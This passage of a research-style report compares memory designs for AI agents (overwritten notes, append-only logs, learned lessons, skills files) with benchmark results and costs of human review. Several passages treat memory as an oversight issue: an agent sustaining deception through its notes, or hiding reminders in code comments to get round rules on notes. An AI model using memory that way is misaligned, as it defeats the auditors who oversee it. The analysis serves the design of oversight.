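Wiping notes between tasks would address one of DeChant's worries, that an agent could use its memory to sustain a deception for a long time. Auditors could still monitor the agent if the software saved them a copy of the notes where the agent can't read it. Wiping would do less to prevent deception within a single task, and it would stop the agent from carrying lessons over to later tasks.

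### A task that lasts for weeks

The distinction between notes within a task and memory between tasks works well when tasks are short. But Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had spent more than a week on genomics research, working largely on its own. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a model to find cells that do the same job in different animals. A rule that wiped notes only at the end of a task would have let such an agent build up a memory for the whole week, and would hardly restrict an agent on a project of several months.

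Wiping the notes every evening would be stricter, but the agent would lose track of its work. A company could instead divide the project into episodes and have a person approve a handover document at the end of each. The time this takes depends on what the person has to read. In AMBER, the append-only agent was reading about 7,400 tokens at step 30 and the overwriting agent about 4,000, so append-only notes added at least 110 tokens per step. At that rate, an agent that took one step a minute would take about 10,000 steps in a week and write more than a million tokens of notes, which would take a person over 50 hours to read. The reviewer would have to rely on a summary, probably written by the agent or another model.

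A memory of that size would also be a problem for the agent, which could no longer see every note at every step as it does in AMBER. It would have to search its notes or condense them. Overwriting keeps the memory short but becomes riskier the longer the task goes on. Suppose that each rewrite preserves a given fact with probability p. After n rewrites, the chance that the fact is still there is

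P = pⁿ

If a fact survives each rewrite with probability p = 0.999, it has a 97% chance of surviving 30 rewrites but less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. This is only a rough guide, because real agents do not treat all facts alike and can rewrite their notes less often. But it suggests that a long task needs a record that nobody overwrites, for usefulness as well as safety.

Memex's design may therefore suit long projects. The agent could freely rewrite a short summary, with the software saving every version of it, while the detailed records stayed fixed. People could then check how the agent's account of its work had changed. Whether this would work over weeks is unknown, since AMBER's tests stopped after 30 steps and AtomMem's longest texts had about 112,000 tokens.

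Long projects also make any rule about notes harder to enforce. An agent that writes software for a month produces thousands of files, and it can leave itself a reminder in a code comment, a test or a planning document. The customer wants to keep those files, so the company can't wipe them along with the notes.

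## Lessons an agent draws from its own past tasks

An agent can also learn from experience by keeping notes on how to do a kind of task better. Suppose the travel assistant books a flight for a passenger called José Núñez:

1. It fills in the airline's form, which rejects the name.
2. It tries again with "Jose Nunez", and the booking goes through.
3. After the task, a model reads the record of both attempts and writes a lesson: "This airline's form rejects accented letters, so leave them out."
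4. When another customer wants to fly with the same airline, the software retrieves the lesson, and the assistant gets the name right the first time.

But suppose a model later merges this lesson with similar notes about two other airlines and writes "Leave accents out of names." The merged lesson omits the condition that made the original correct. When the assistant follows it on a railway website that checks names against identity cards, the booking fails.

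If the assistant may edit its lessons, it can restore the condition. If it may only add lessons, it can write a second one about railways, but a search might return only the first. If it has only raw records of past bookings, it has to find the relevant ones and work out the lesson each time. A bad lesson is also harder to notice than an outdated address, because no customer will mention that it is no longer true, so the assistant has to infer this from failed bookings.

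### Dynamic Cheatsheet

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model answers a series of questions with the help of a memory. In a separate call, the same model decides what to add, change or remove in the memory. It is never given the correct answers, so it has to judge its own work.

The system was most successful on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles without a memory. With one, it solved 99%, because early on it wrote a Python program that tried every combination, then saved the program and reused it. It scored 19% with similar instructions but an empty memory, and 6% when the software pasted in the three most similar earlier puzzles with the model's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never saved such a program, and its score rose only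 from 12% to 14%.

Weaker models gained less. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the memory than without it on a set of competition mathematics problems. Suzgun and colleagues explain that a model has few solutions worth saving if it rarely finds correct ones.

They also noticed that updating the memory could erase content. The model had to write the whole memory out again, and sometimes it wrote a remark that the previous content was preserved instead of copying it.

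### Collapse, and a way to avoid it

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, saw an extreme case of this when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

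In ACE, the paper's own system, one model call attempts the task, a second looks for lessons in the attempt, and a third turns these into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a list, counts how often each has helped or harmed, and removes near-duplicates, so a model never rewrites the whole memory. The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3.1. The AppWorld column averages four scores, two of them from a harder set of tasks.

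| Memory | AppWorld | Two finance benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Worked examples in the context window | 46.0% | 69.6% |
| ACE, learning without correct answers | 57.2% | 77.1% |
| ACE, learning with correct answers | 59.4% | 81.9% |

ACE also beat Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, by 59.5% to 51.9%, when both learned during the test. This result is weak evidence that models need to overwrite their lessons, because ACE mostly adds to its list. To run ACE on an append-only store, a developer would only have to make the software count uses and hide duplicates when it reads the store.

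### What editing adds to an append-only store

Stronger evidence for editing comes from experiments that took it away. Qian and Ren (2026), in *EvoGraph-Mem*, built a system that records which tasks each lesson helped with and which it failed on. For a new task, the software finds similar earlier tasks and gives each lesson a score:

r = s − λc

Here s is the number of those tasks where the lesson helped, c is the number where it failed, and λ sets the penalty for failures. After the task, a separate model call decides whether to keep, archive or revise each lesson the agent used, and whether to add a new one.

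Qian and Ren compared the full system with a version that could only add and keep lessons. They tested both on three benchmarks: planning games, claims to check against evidence, and questions that combine several facts. The full system scored 4 to 5 points higher with GPT-4o-mini and 4 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B.

Archiving may have mattered more than revising. On the planning games, GPT-4o-mini scored 26% when it could only add and keep lessons, 34% when it could also archive them, and 31% when it could both archive and revise them. The revisions may not have improved the lessons much. In the published example, the revision kept the advice to check claims against several authoritative sources and added a reminder to consider the context.

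EvoGraph-Mem never erases anything. It revises a lesson by archiving the old version and adding a new one. An append-only store could do the same if a model were allowed to add a note that an earlier lesson no longer applied. The 4 to 5 points therefore measure the value of judging lessons after using them, which does not require erasing the old text. Qian and Ren did not compare lessons with raw records.

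Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested append-only lessons in a system called ShareMem, which lets different users' agents share lessons about how to do tasks but keeps each user's preferences private. One of their benchmarks, MemoryCode, tests whether an agent follows coding rules that a user gave in earlier sessions. They ran it with Qwen 3.6-27B, first letting a model revise and remove lessons, then letting it only add them.

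| What the agent could search | Change with append-only lessons |
|---|---|
| Lessons from the user's own history | −2.00 points |
| Those and other users' lessons | −3.70 points |
| Those and other users' preferences | −4.53 points |

The append-only version accumulated between 462 and 493 shared lessons in three runs, while the editable version ended with between 1 and 40. The agent saw only five lessons at a time, and the search on this benchmark did not filter out repeated text, so near-copies probably took up some of the five places. Filtering them out during the search might have recovered part of the loss without any editing. Hu, Zhao and colleagues also prevented the model from seeing existing lessons when it wrote new ones in the append-only version, so the loss of 2.00 to 4.53 points is the combined effect of two changes.

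### Repeated rewriting

The main case against editing comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, models turned experiences that should have helped, such as successful attempts and correct solutions, into lessons over many updates. On ScienceWorld, a text-based set of simple science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell, sometimes below the score with no memory.

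Agent Workflow Memory turns an agent's past attempts into step-by-step procedures. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent's success rate fell from 64% with procedures drawn from 8 examples to 20% with 128, which was no better than having no memory. One procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and removing that procedure alone raised the success rate.

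They also used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 puzzles in one set without a memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, updating its lessons after each puzzle while it could see the correct solution. By the tenth round, it solved only about half of the puzzles.

Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had chosen puzzles the model had already solved, and a model can fail a puzzle it solved before. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives better evidence. Average accuracy over ten runs fell from 55% after the first round of updates to 39% after the tenth, and the choice of puzzles can't explain that decline.

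To find the cause, Zhang, Lin and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. After 400 updates, it scored as follows on 50 new puzzles:

| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Lessons the model can rewrite | 43% |
| Lessons it can only add, with earlier ones in view | 50% |
| Lessons it can add or delete | 64% |
| Lessons it can only add, with earlier ones hidden | 70% |
| Raw records | 77% |

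Rewriting did the most damage, and deleting helped. Hiding the earlier lessons also helped, presumably because mistakes in them could no longer affect new ones. The results for the three restricted designs seem to come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. The raw records also had an advantage because they contained correct solutions in code. Records with solutions in ordinary language scored 70%, the same as the best set of lessons.

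In another experiment, the agent could choose whether to keep raw records, delete them or consolidate them into lessons. It mostly kept the raw records. According to the paper's abstract, agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate at every update. But the ten-run averages in the appendix do not show a doubling. After 400 updates, the agents with a choice scored 49%, 40% and 55%, depending on how many examples they received at once, and the others scored 43%, 48% and 59%.

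There is better evidence that raw records help. The agent kept nearly all the gain from memory when it could use only its raw records to solve new puzzles, but did no better than with no memory when it could use only its lessons.

In the test most relevant to a ban on self-editing, OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, had full control over its own memory. It ran with four different models, and all four did better at first and then declined.

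| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Luck inflates the best scores, since each is the highest of several results on 50 puzzles. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem. By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher with its memory than without one.

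Long prompts didn't cause the decline. Padding a prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatically improved prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with a damaged memory from 48% to 66%, but the new prompt included instructions to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

### Who decides what to keep

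Raw records cause problems of their own when they contain mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store whole past attempts and use the most similar ones as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This tendency, which the paper calls experience-following, lets an agent repeat its successes, but it also spreads errors, because the agent copies a bad attempt and then stores the copy.

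Of three agents based on GPT-4o-mini, one wrote code to query medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each began with 100 to 180 examples. The table shows how often they succeeded under different rules for storing new attempts.

| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
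| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records that prove unhelpful | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

In the strict check that Xiong and colleagues call human evaluation, software simulated the human judge by comparing each attempt with the correct answer. Few companies would have such a check for everyday work, since an agent is most useful when nobody knows the answer yet.

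In the last row, the software also deletes a record if the agent has used it several times and has mostly done badly on those tasks. When a language model judged the results instead, this rule raised accuracy by less than a point on medical records but lowered it by 3 points on driving and almost 8 on network attacks.

A log of every attempt can therefore be a poor source of examples. But a fixed program can hide the bad records from the agent, as it can with outdated facts, so the agent doesn't need permission to edit its memory.

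### Why the results differ

Differences in feedback explain much of the disagreement about raw records. The records in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' experiments mostly came from expert demonstrations or correct solutions, while many of the attempts stored in Xiong and colleagues' experiments had failed.

How useful lessons are also depends on feedback. On a task of labeling terms in financial documents, ACE scored 67.3% when it learned during the test without access to the correct answers, compared with 70.7% for the same model with no memory. Hu, Zhao and colleagues found that shared lessons about using websites lowered performance by 5.9 points when they came from agents' own attempts instead of human demonstrations.

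But strict filtering can leave an agent with too little to learn from. When Hu, Zhao and colleagues accepted only nearly perfect attempts, agents' own lessons covered about 7 websites instead of 57, and their success rate fell by 2.6 points.

Repeated rewriting made GPT-5.4's lessons worse even when the model could see correct solutions. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower when a model updated the lessons batch by batch than when it wrote them all in one pass. The lessons declined faster when a batch mixed different types of task. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, lessons from batches of 32 examples scored 59% after 400 updates, compared with 43% when the model updated them after every example. The travel company might therefore do better to collect records for a month and then have a separate model write lessons about one type of booking at a time. That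 would also comply with a ban on the acting agent editing its own memory.

Stronger models are better at finding solutions worth saving, and their lessons may stay useful for longer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran seven memory systems, including ACE, Mem0 and Letta, with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 on AppWorld and WebShop. In 12 of the 14 comparisons, Claude Sonnet 5 fell less from its best score than GPT-5.4-mini did. But GPT-5.5, which had the highest score of the four models in the OpenCode test, ended 10 points below its score with no memory.

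The length of a test matters because lessons often help at first. Dynamic Cheatsheet's question sets had between 30 and 250 questions each. The OpenCode agents peaked after 32 to 128 updates, so an experiment that stopped there would have shown only improvement. The similarity of the tasks also matters. One program solves every Game of 24 puzzle, whereas a travel assistant using hundreds of websites would need many lessons that apply under different conditions.

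### Lessons compared with raw records

A rule that allowed only raw records would prohibit every lesson system above. The next table compares the best lesson system with the best way of using raw records, to estimate how much worse agents would perform under this rule. The results come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues, and a positive number means lessons did better.

| Model | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
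|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −4 | −21 | −4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −7 | −7 | −28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +4 | −9 | −31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3 | not tested | not tested |

The records in these tests were shortened versions of each attempt, and the software never merged them. If a model did the shortening, a ban on all writing by models would also forbid these records. For GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, the best set of records was one from which a model could delete entries. Without that set, the gap would be 2 points instead of 7. The large gaps on WebShop may also exaggerate the problem, since the researchers fully tested only Agent Workflow Memory there.

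Lessons did better in the studies that introduced lesson systems. ACE beat worked examples by 13 points on AppWorld and by 6 and 18.5 points on the two finance benchmarks. Its larger lead on AppWorld may be due to the different model or to a weaker choice of examples for comparison. In 16 comparisons across two models and eight sets of questions, the better version of Dynamic Cheatsheet had a median lead of 3 points over retrieval of unedited answers. The results ranged from 0.4 points behind to 93 points ahead.

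The measured gap ranges from 31 points in favor of raw records to 93 points in favor of lessons. The two largest gains from lessons, both for Dynamic Cheatsheet, were 93 points on the Game of 24 and 40 points on a similar arithmetic task. Without these two results, the largest gain is 18.5 points. Both came from short programs that the model saved and reused. If a person had checked each program once and put it in a read-only store, the agent would have kept nearly all of the benefit.

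## Instructions written by people and instructions written by agents

Developers already have a common format, called a skill, for storing programs and advice that someone has checked. A skill is a folder of reusable instructions and scripts. The travel company might have one for group bookings, with a page of instructions, a script that splits 40 passengers into reservations an airline will accept, and a list of airlines' group desks. When a task begins, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. If a skill looks useful, the agent opens its instructions and runs its scripts as needed.

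Many programmers also keep an instruction file in each code project, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It might explain how to run the tests or which style to follow. The agent's software loads the whole file into the context window at the start of a session, so the file works much like MemGPT's core memory.

These files are a human-curated store if people write them and the agent only reads them. Agents can also write them, so researchers can compare files written by people with files written by agents on the same tasks.

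### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks, such as analyzing hedge funds' regulatory filings or scheduling a factory's machines. Most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with one or more skills that people wrote, and a program checks the result. Contributors had to take the skills from public collections or their own earlier work, and a skill could not contain the answer to a particular task. The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without.

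The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Natural science tasks gained the most (28.8 points), while software engineering gained 11.6 and mathematics 9.7. Models probably learn more about programming and mathematics during training, so they have less to gain from skills. Tasks with short or medium-length instructions gained about 20 points, but the five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7.

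The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale and public skills averaged 6.2, so a typical human-curated store might help less than the benchmark's did.

Li, Liu and colleagues also had agents write their own skills, using three of the configurations:

| Configuration | No skills | Skills the agent wrote beforehand | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
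| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. The agents wrote these skills before any attempt at the task. They could read the task and look at its files, but they were told not to solve it and received no test results. A fresh session with the same model then attempted the task using the skills. The experiment therefore measures how well agents can guess what will be useful, rather than how well they learn from experience.

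Some of the agents' guesses were confident but wrong. In one task, which required calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent's skill included a conversion from millimeters that the human-curated skill warned against, and the answers were off by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimeter reading as well. Li, Liu and colleagues also examined 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI and found that the agent never opened the skills in 10 of them. Unopened skills couldn't have misled the agent, so part of the drop on those two configurations probably has another cause.

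### Rules that only the skill contained

Some of the benefit of human-curated skills came from supplying information that the task descriptions left out. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, compared the benchmark's task descriptions with its grading programs and skills. In one task, the agent must calculate the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. The usual formula for distances on a sphere gives 3,553 km. The grader's answer, 3,878 km, comes from a particular map projection that is named in the skill but not in the task description.

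Zhang and Long found similar gaps in a spreadsheet task and in a flood task whose description does not define a flood. Pass rates on these three tasks rose by an average of 68 points with skills. Leaving them out reduces the average gain from 17.6 points to 15.3. The 17.6 figure is higher than the benchmark's own 16.6 because Zhang and Long used a different set of runs and weighted them differently. They did not check every task, so there may be more gaps.

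Zhang and Long's analysis also suggests that skills seldom do much harm. They found significant gains on 30 of the 83 tasks they could test and no significant losses, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues had reported lower scores with skills on 13 tasks. With three attempts per condition, though, Zhang and Long were likely to detect only losses of more than about 24 to 30 points on a task.

Unstated rules are a flaw in a benchmark but normal in a workplace. The travel company's accounts department might reject any invoice that lists the booking fee separately, and no customer would think to mention this in a request. Employees know the rule, but an agent has to be told or find out by failing. The 15.3 points may therefore understate how much human-written instructions help a company.

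### Instruction files for code

Instruction files have much smaller effects than skills. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file the agent had generated, and with no file.

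On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and the generated files lowered it by 2. Neither result differed significantly from having no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). On 300 tasks from better-known projects, where only generated files were available, those files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points. The generated files also made the agents' work 20% to 23% more expensive.

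The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a tool that installs software packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Extra instructions led them to run more tests and read more files, which cost money without solving many more problems. Most of the generated files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner, because agents can explore the code themselves.

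*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no effect on success in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 55.6% of its tasks with the developers' file in its context and 53.3% without it. Codex solved 56.9% with the file and 58.8% without. The experiment was small, and Khatri estimates that it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

Khatri looked at attempts that had nearly passed and found that the agents had made engineering mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented. One task required code that renews a login before it expires, but the agent wrote code that tried again after the login had failed.

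A file can still save time. One project's file contained a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished almost a quarter sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex showed no such effect.

Banning agents from writing instruction files seems to do no harm and may save some money. But the agents in these studies wrote their files before they had worked on the tasks, as agents did in SkillsBench.

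### Skills revised after practice

Results change when agents can test their skills before finishing them. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system in which four fresh agents each try a different approach to a practice task. Another agent compares the successes with the failures and writes a skill. Four more agents then try the skill, and the agent that wrote it makes corrections based on where it misled them or whether they ignored it. A separate session checks that the skill does not simply contain file names or answers from the practice task.

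Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, gave the writing agent more freedom in October 2026. Their system, Skill-infinity, works like this:

1. An agent attempts a practice task with a starting skill that contains only generic advice.
2. A second agent, the optimizer, reads the record of the attempt and the test results to find out what went wrong.
3. The optimizer writes one or two revised skills. For each, it predicts what will improve and states what result would prove it wrong.
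4. Fresh agents try the revisions, and a program scores them.
5. A reviewer, which is a separate model session that cannot see the optimizer's reasoning, rejects revisions that change nothing important, that agents never open or that do not work as written.
6. The optimizer decides which version to keep and whether to continue, up to a limit of four revisions.

The optimizer's own instructions are also a skill. Before the main experiment, it used the same procedure to improve them on several practice problems.

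Both studies used 83 of the SkillsBench tasks:

| Skills | Claude Opus 4.6, tests by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna, tests by Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent beforehand | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Anthropic's skill-writing guide, without human help | 33.9% | 48.0% |
| Human-curated | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| SkillEvolver | 56.9% | 54.5% |
| Skill-infinity | not tested | 60.7% |

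Skills that agents wrote beforehand made little difference here, so the large losses in SkillsBench may not be typical. With practice and revision, agents' skills did better than people's, but the size of the lead is uncertain. SkillEvolver was 13 points ahead of human-curated skills with Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 points behind with GPT-6 Luna. Skill-infinity was 4.3 points ahead, but it scored only 55.9% when the optimizer used its original instructions. It still led by 5.3 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 3.6 points when GPT-6 Luna ran in different agent software.

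People still wrote better skills in three of the eight domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Human-curated | Skill-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 14 | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science | 14 | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Office work | 14 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Media | 9 | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 41.8% | 47.3% |
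| Mathematics | 5 | 40.0% | 92.0% |

Skill-infinity leads by 4.3 points, 3.1 of which come from the five mathematics tasks.

People and agents also seem to know different things. On tasks that agents could not pass without a skill but often passed with a human-curated one, the pass rate was 58.5% with human-curated skills and 29.2% with Skill-infinity. On tasks that agents never passed, either without a skill or with a human-curated one, the pass rate with Skill-infinity was 30.5%. Tao and colleagues sorted the tasks using these same scores, which exaggerates both differences. Even so, a store that combined the two kinds of skill would probably do better than either alone.

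Producing each skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens. About 8.2 million of the input tokens were repeated text. If that text costs 90% less, the input costs as much as 1.3 million ordinary tokens. Improving the optimizer's instructions took as many tokens as producing 11 skills, but that happens only once. SkillEvolver used a similar number of tokens, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it cost $3.92 per skill, including the final test.

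### How similar practice was to the test

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had their agents practice on a close variant of each final test task, with different data and file names but the same kind of tests and the same form of output. The system wrote a separate skill for each task and finished it before the final test began. Tao and colleagues used the same practice versions.

The human authors had no such advantage, because they had written their skills for a whole class of problems. The optimizer could also read the tests and reference solutions for the practice tasks. One task involves exporting the parts of a 3D scene to separate files. After a failed attempt, the optimizer read the program that had produced the correct answers, found the rule it used to assign shapes to parts, and wrote a script that applied it. Agents had failed every run with the starting skill, but they passed all five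 test runs with the new one.

If a test task depends on an unstated rule like the one about map projections, its practice version probably does too, and an optimizer that reads the tests can learn the rule. The results therefore do not show that agents write better general instructions than people. A fairer comparison would give human authors the same practice tasks and test results, which neither study did.

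Practice can also teach the wrong lesson. One task was to fill in a California court form, but the practice version used a medical form. The agent learned to leave a field empty when the description did not mention it. That was right for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that a claimant must mark "no". Agents passed all four runs without a skill and failed all five with the skill from practice. A second round of practice made the mistake worse, because the agents practiced on the medical form again.

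Everyday work seldom offers such clear feedback. Skill-infinity needs a program that can score each attempt reliably, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. The travel company could write a program to check a booking's dates, names and fare, but it would struggle to write one that judges whether an itinerary suits a couple with a baby. Without good feedback, agents often write worse lessons, as on the financial labeling task where ACE scored below a model without memory.

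### Writing offline and mounting read-only

None of these gains required the acting agent to edit its memory. The agents that took the final test received a finished skill, and nothing about it changed during the test. A company could use the same arrangement and add a person:

1. A program records every booking.
2. Overnight, a separate agent chooses a type of booking that often fails and practices it on a test copy of the booking system.
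3. It writes or revises a skill, and fresh agents try it.
4. A person reads the changes and the test results, then approves or rejects them.
5. The software copies the approved skill to a folder that the booking agents can read but not change.

This would comply with a ban on self-editing and, on SkillsBench, would keep all of the measured benefit. With GPT-6 Luna, requiring people to write every word would lower the best score for a single source of skills from 60.7% to 56.4%. Without that rule, a developer could also use whichever author did better in each domain, which gives about 65%, so the loss could be as much as 9 points. Choosing the winners after seeing their scores inflates that figure.

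The optimizer's instructions do not need constant editing either. Tao and colleagues improved them once and then reused them for all 83 skills. *FreeEvolve* (2026), from the same month, reports a similar result. Researchers froze instructions for improving an agent and moved them to new environments, where they still worked better than the original version. The agents in those environments could presumably still make other changes, so the result applies only to freezing the improvement instructions.

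The main drawback of offline writing is delay. If an airline changes its booking form in the morning, every agent has to discover the change for itself until someone approves a new skill. An agent that can keep notes during a task would often recover by trying again, so the company might lose a few minutes on each booking but still complete it. The delay would matter more for work that changes every hour.

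Nobody has measured how human approval affects the quality of skills. A reviewer who knows court forms might have noticed the bad rule about empty fields, but it looks sensible enough that other reviewers might have approved it. Tao and colleagues recommend that people check what a skill does and when agents load it before using it, because a skill can contain scripts that an agent runs without asking anyone.

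### What human review costs

The cost of review depends on the number of entries n, the minutes m that each one takes and the hourly wage w:

Cost per day = n × (m ÷ 60) × w

Suppose a reviewer costs $50 an hour, including overheads. A short note such as "prefers window seats" might take one minute to check against the conversation. A skill takes longer because the main file of a typical public skill has about 1,200 tokens, or around four minutes of reading, and the reviewer also has to check that it is right. The maintainers of SkillsBench spent at least 30 minutes on each submission that passed their automatic checks. Each submission included a task and its tests as well as the skills, so 30 minutes is a cautious estimate for a skill alone.

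| What people review | Entries per day | Minutes each | Hours per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new skill each day | 1 | 30 | 0.5 | $25 |
| Skills for a large company | 20 | 30 | 10 | $500 |
| Customer notes at a small company | 1,000 | 1 | 17 | $833 |
| Customer notes at a very large company | 1,000,000 | 1 | 16,667 | $833,333 |
| Every public skill from the busiest day on record | 33,692 | 30 | 16,846 | $842,300 |

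Li, Liu and colleagues found that skill publishing peaked in April 2026, when people and agents worldwide published 33,692 skills in one day. The last row uses that figure.

One person working eight hours a day could review 16 skills or 480 notes daily. A team of ten could review 160 skills or 4,800 notes a day, for about $1 million a year. Few companies need 160 new skills a day, but a company with a few hundred thousand active customers could easily produce more than 4,800 notes a day. Reviewing a million notes a day would require more than 2,000 people.

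How often agents use an entry matters as much as how many entries there are. Reviewing a skill costs $25, about six times what SkillEvolver spent to produce one, but if agents use the skill 500 times, the review costs 5 cents per use. Reviewing a note about one customer's seat preference costs only 83 cents, but if she flies four times a year, that is 21 cents per booking in the first year. By comparison, an entire customer-support episode with a fact store cost less than a tenth of a cent in MERIT.

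Reviewing agents' drafts may even cost less than having people write skills. A skill that took a specialist four hours to write would cost $200 at the same wage, while an agent's draft and a 30-minute review would cost about $29. Later changes should take less time to review, because SkillEvolver corrects parts of a skill instead of rewriting it, and the reviewer can read just those parts. That advantage would disappear if the company let a model rewrite its lessons after every task, since each rewrite would need a new review.

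Human approval therefore looks affordable for skills that many agents share but impractical for notes about individual customers. Cheaper safeguards exist for those notes. A fixed program can store facts from the conversation with their dates, and the customer can correct them when the assistant shows her the booking. The company could also have people check a random sample, which would take about 21 reviewers for 1% of a million daily notes. This might reveal that the assistant often gets seat preferences wrong, but the reviewers would never see about 99% of the individual mistakes.

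## Agent-written memory in products since 2024

AI companies now keep notes about hundreds of millions of users. In ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot, a model writes most of them without being asked. The three products differ in whether the model that talks to the user may also change older notes.

The word "memory" covers several features that a company can adopt separately. One product may only search past conversations, which requires no writing. Another may let a model save entries without a request from the user, and may also let it rewrite or delete them later. A product advertised as having memory therefore may not let its agent edit anything.

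### ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. It kept these in a list that users could read and delete from. By September 2024 the feature had reached free users and business plans, and ChatGPT showed a notice whenever it updated the list.

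OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes two weaknesses of this design. The model wrote entries only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip, so it missed facts that came up in passing. Entries also went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reads past chats and picks out what is worth knowing about the user. It supplemented the list for about a year. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* reported that in October 2025 ChatGPT also began to manage the list itself by giving less weight to subjects the user had stopped mentioning.

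In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing the list with a new version of dreaming. When a user's trip to Singapore is over, for example, it can change the note about the upcoming trip to describe a past one. This makes ChatGPT's memory similar to a system with a separate curator, because most of the writing happens outside the conversation. OpenAI gave accuracy and scale as its reasons and did not mention the risk of an agent editing its own record.

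Where the option is available, users can return to the old list, whose entries stay until the user deletes them. The new memory is harder to inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users see a summary, which may omit some of what ChatGPT can draw on. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but does not delete its source. The old list made it easier to satisfy DeChant's first principle, that users should be able to interpret the memories.

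OpenAI seems to turn memory on by default for personal accounts. When it extended memory to all past chats in 2025, it excluded people who had already opted out, which implies that everyone else had it on.

### Claude

Claude's memory changed in the opposite direction. At first Claude could only search past chats, and only when a user told it to. An Anthropic spokesperson told the technology site BGR that this was not persistent memory and that Claude would not build a profile of the user (*Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*).

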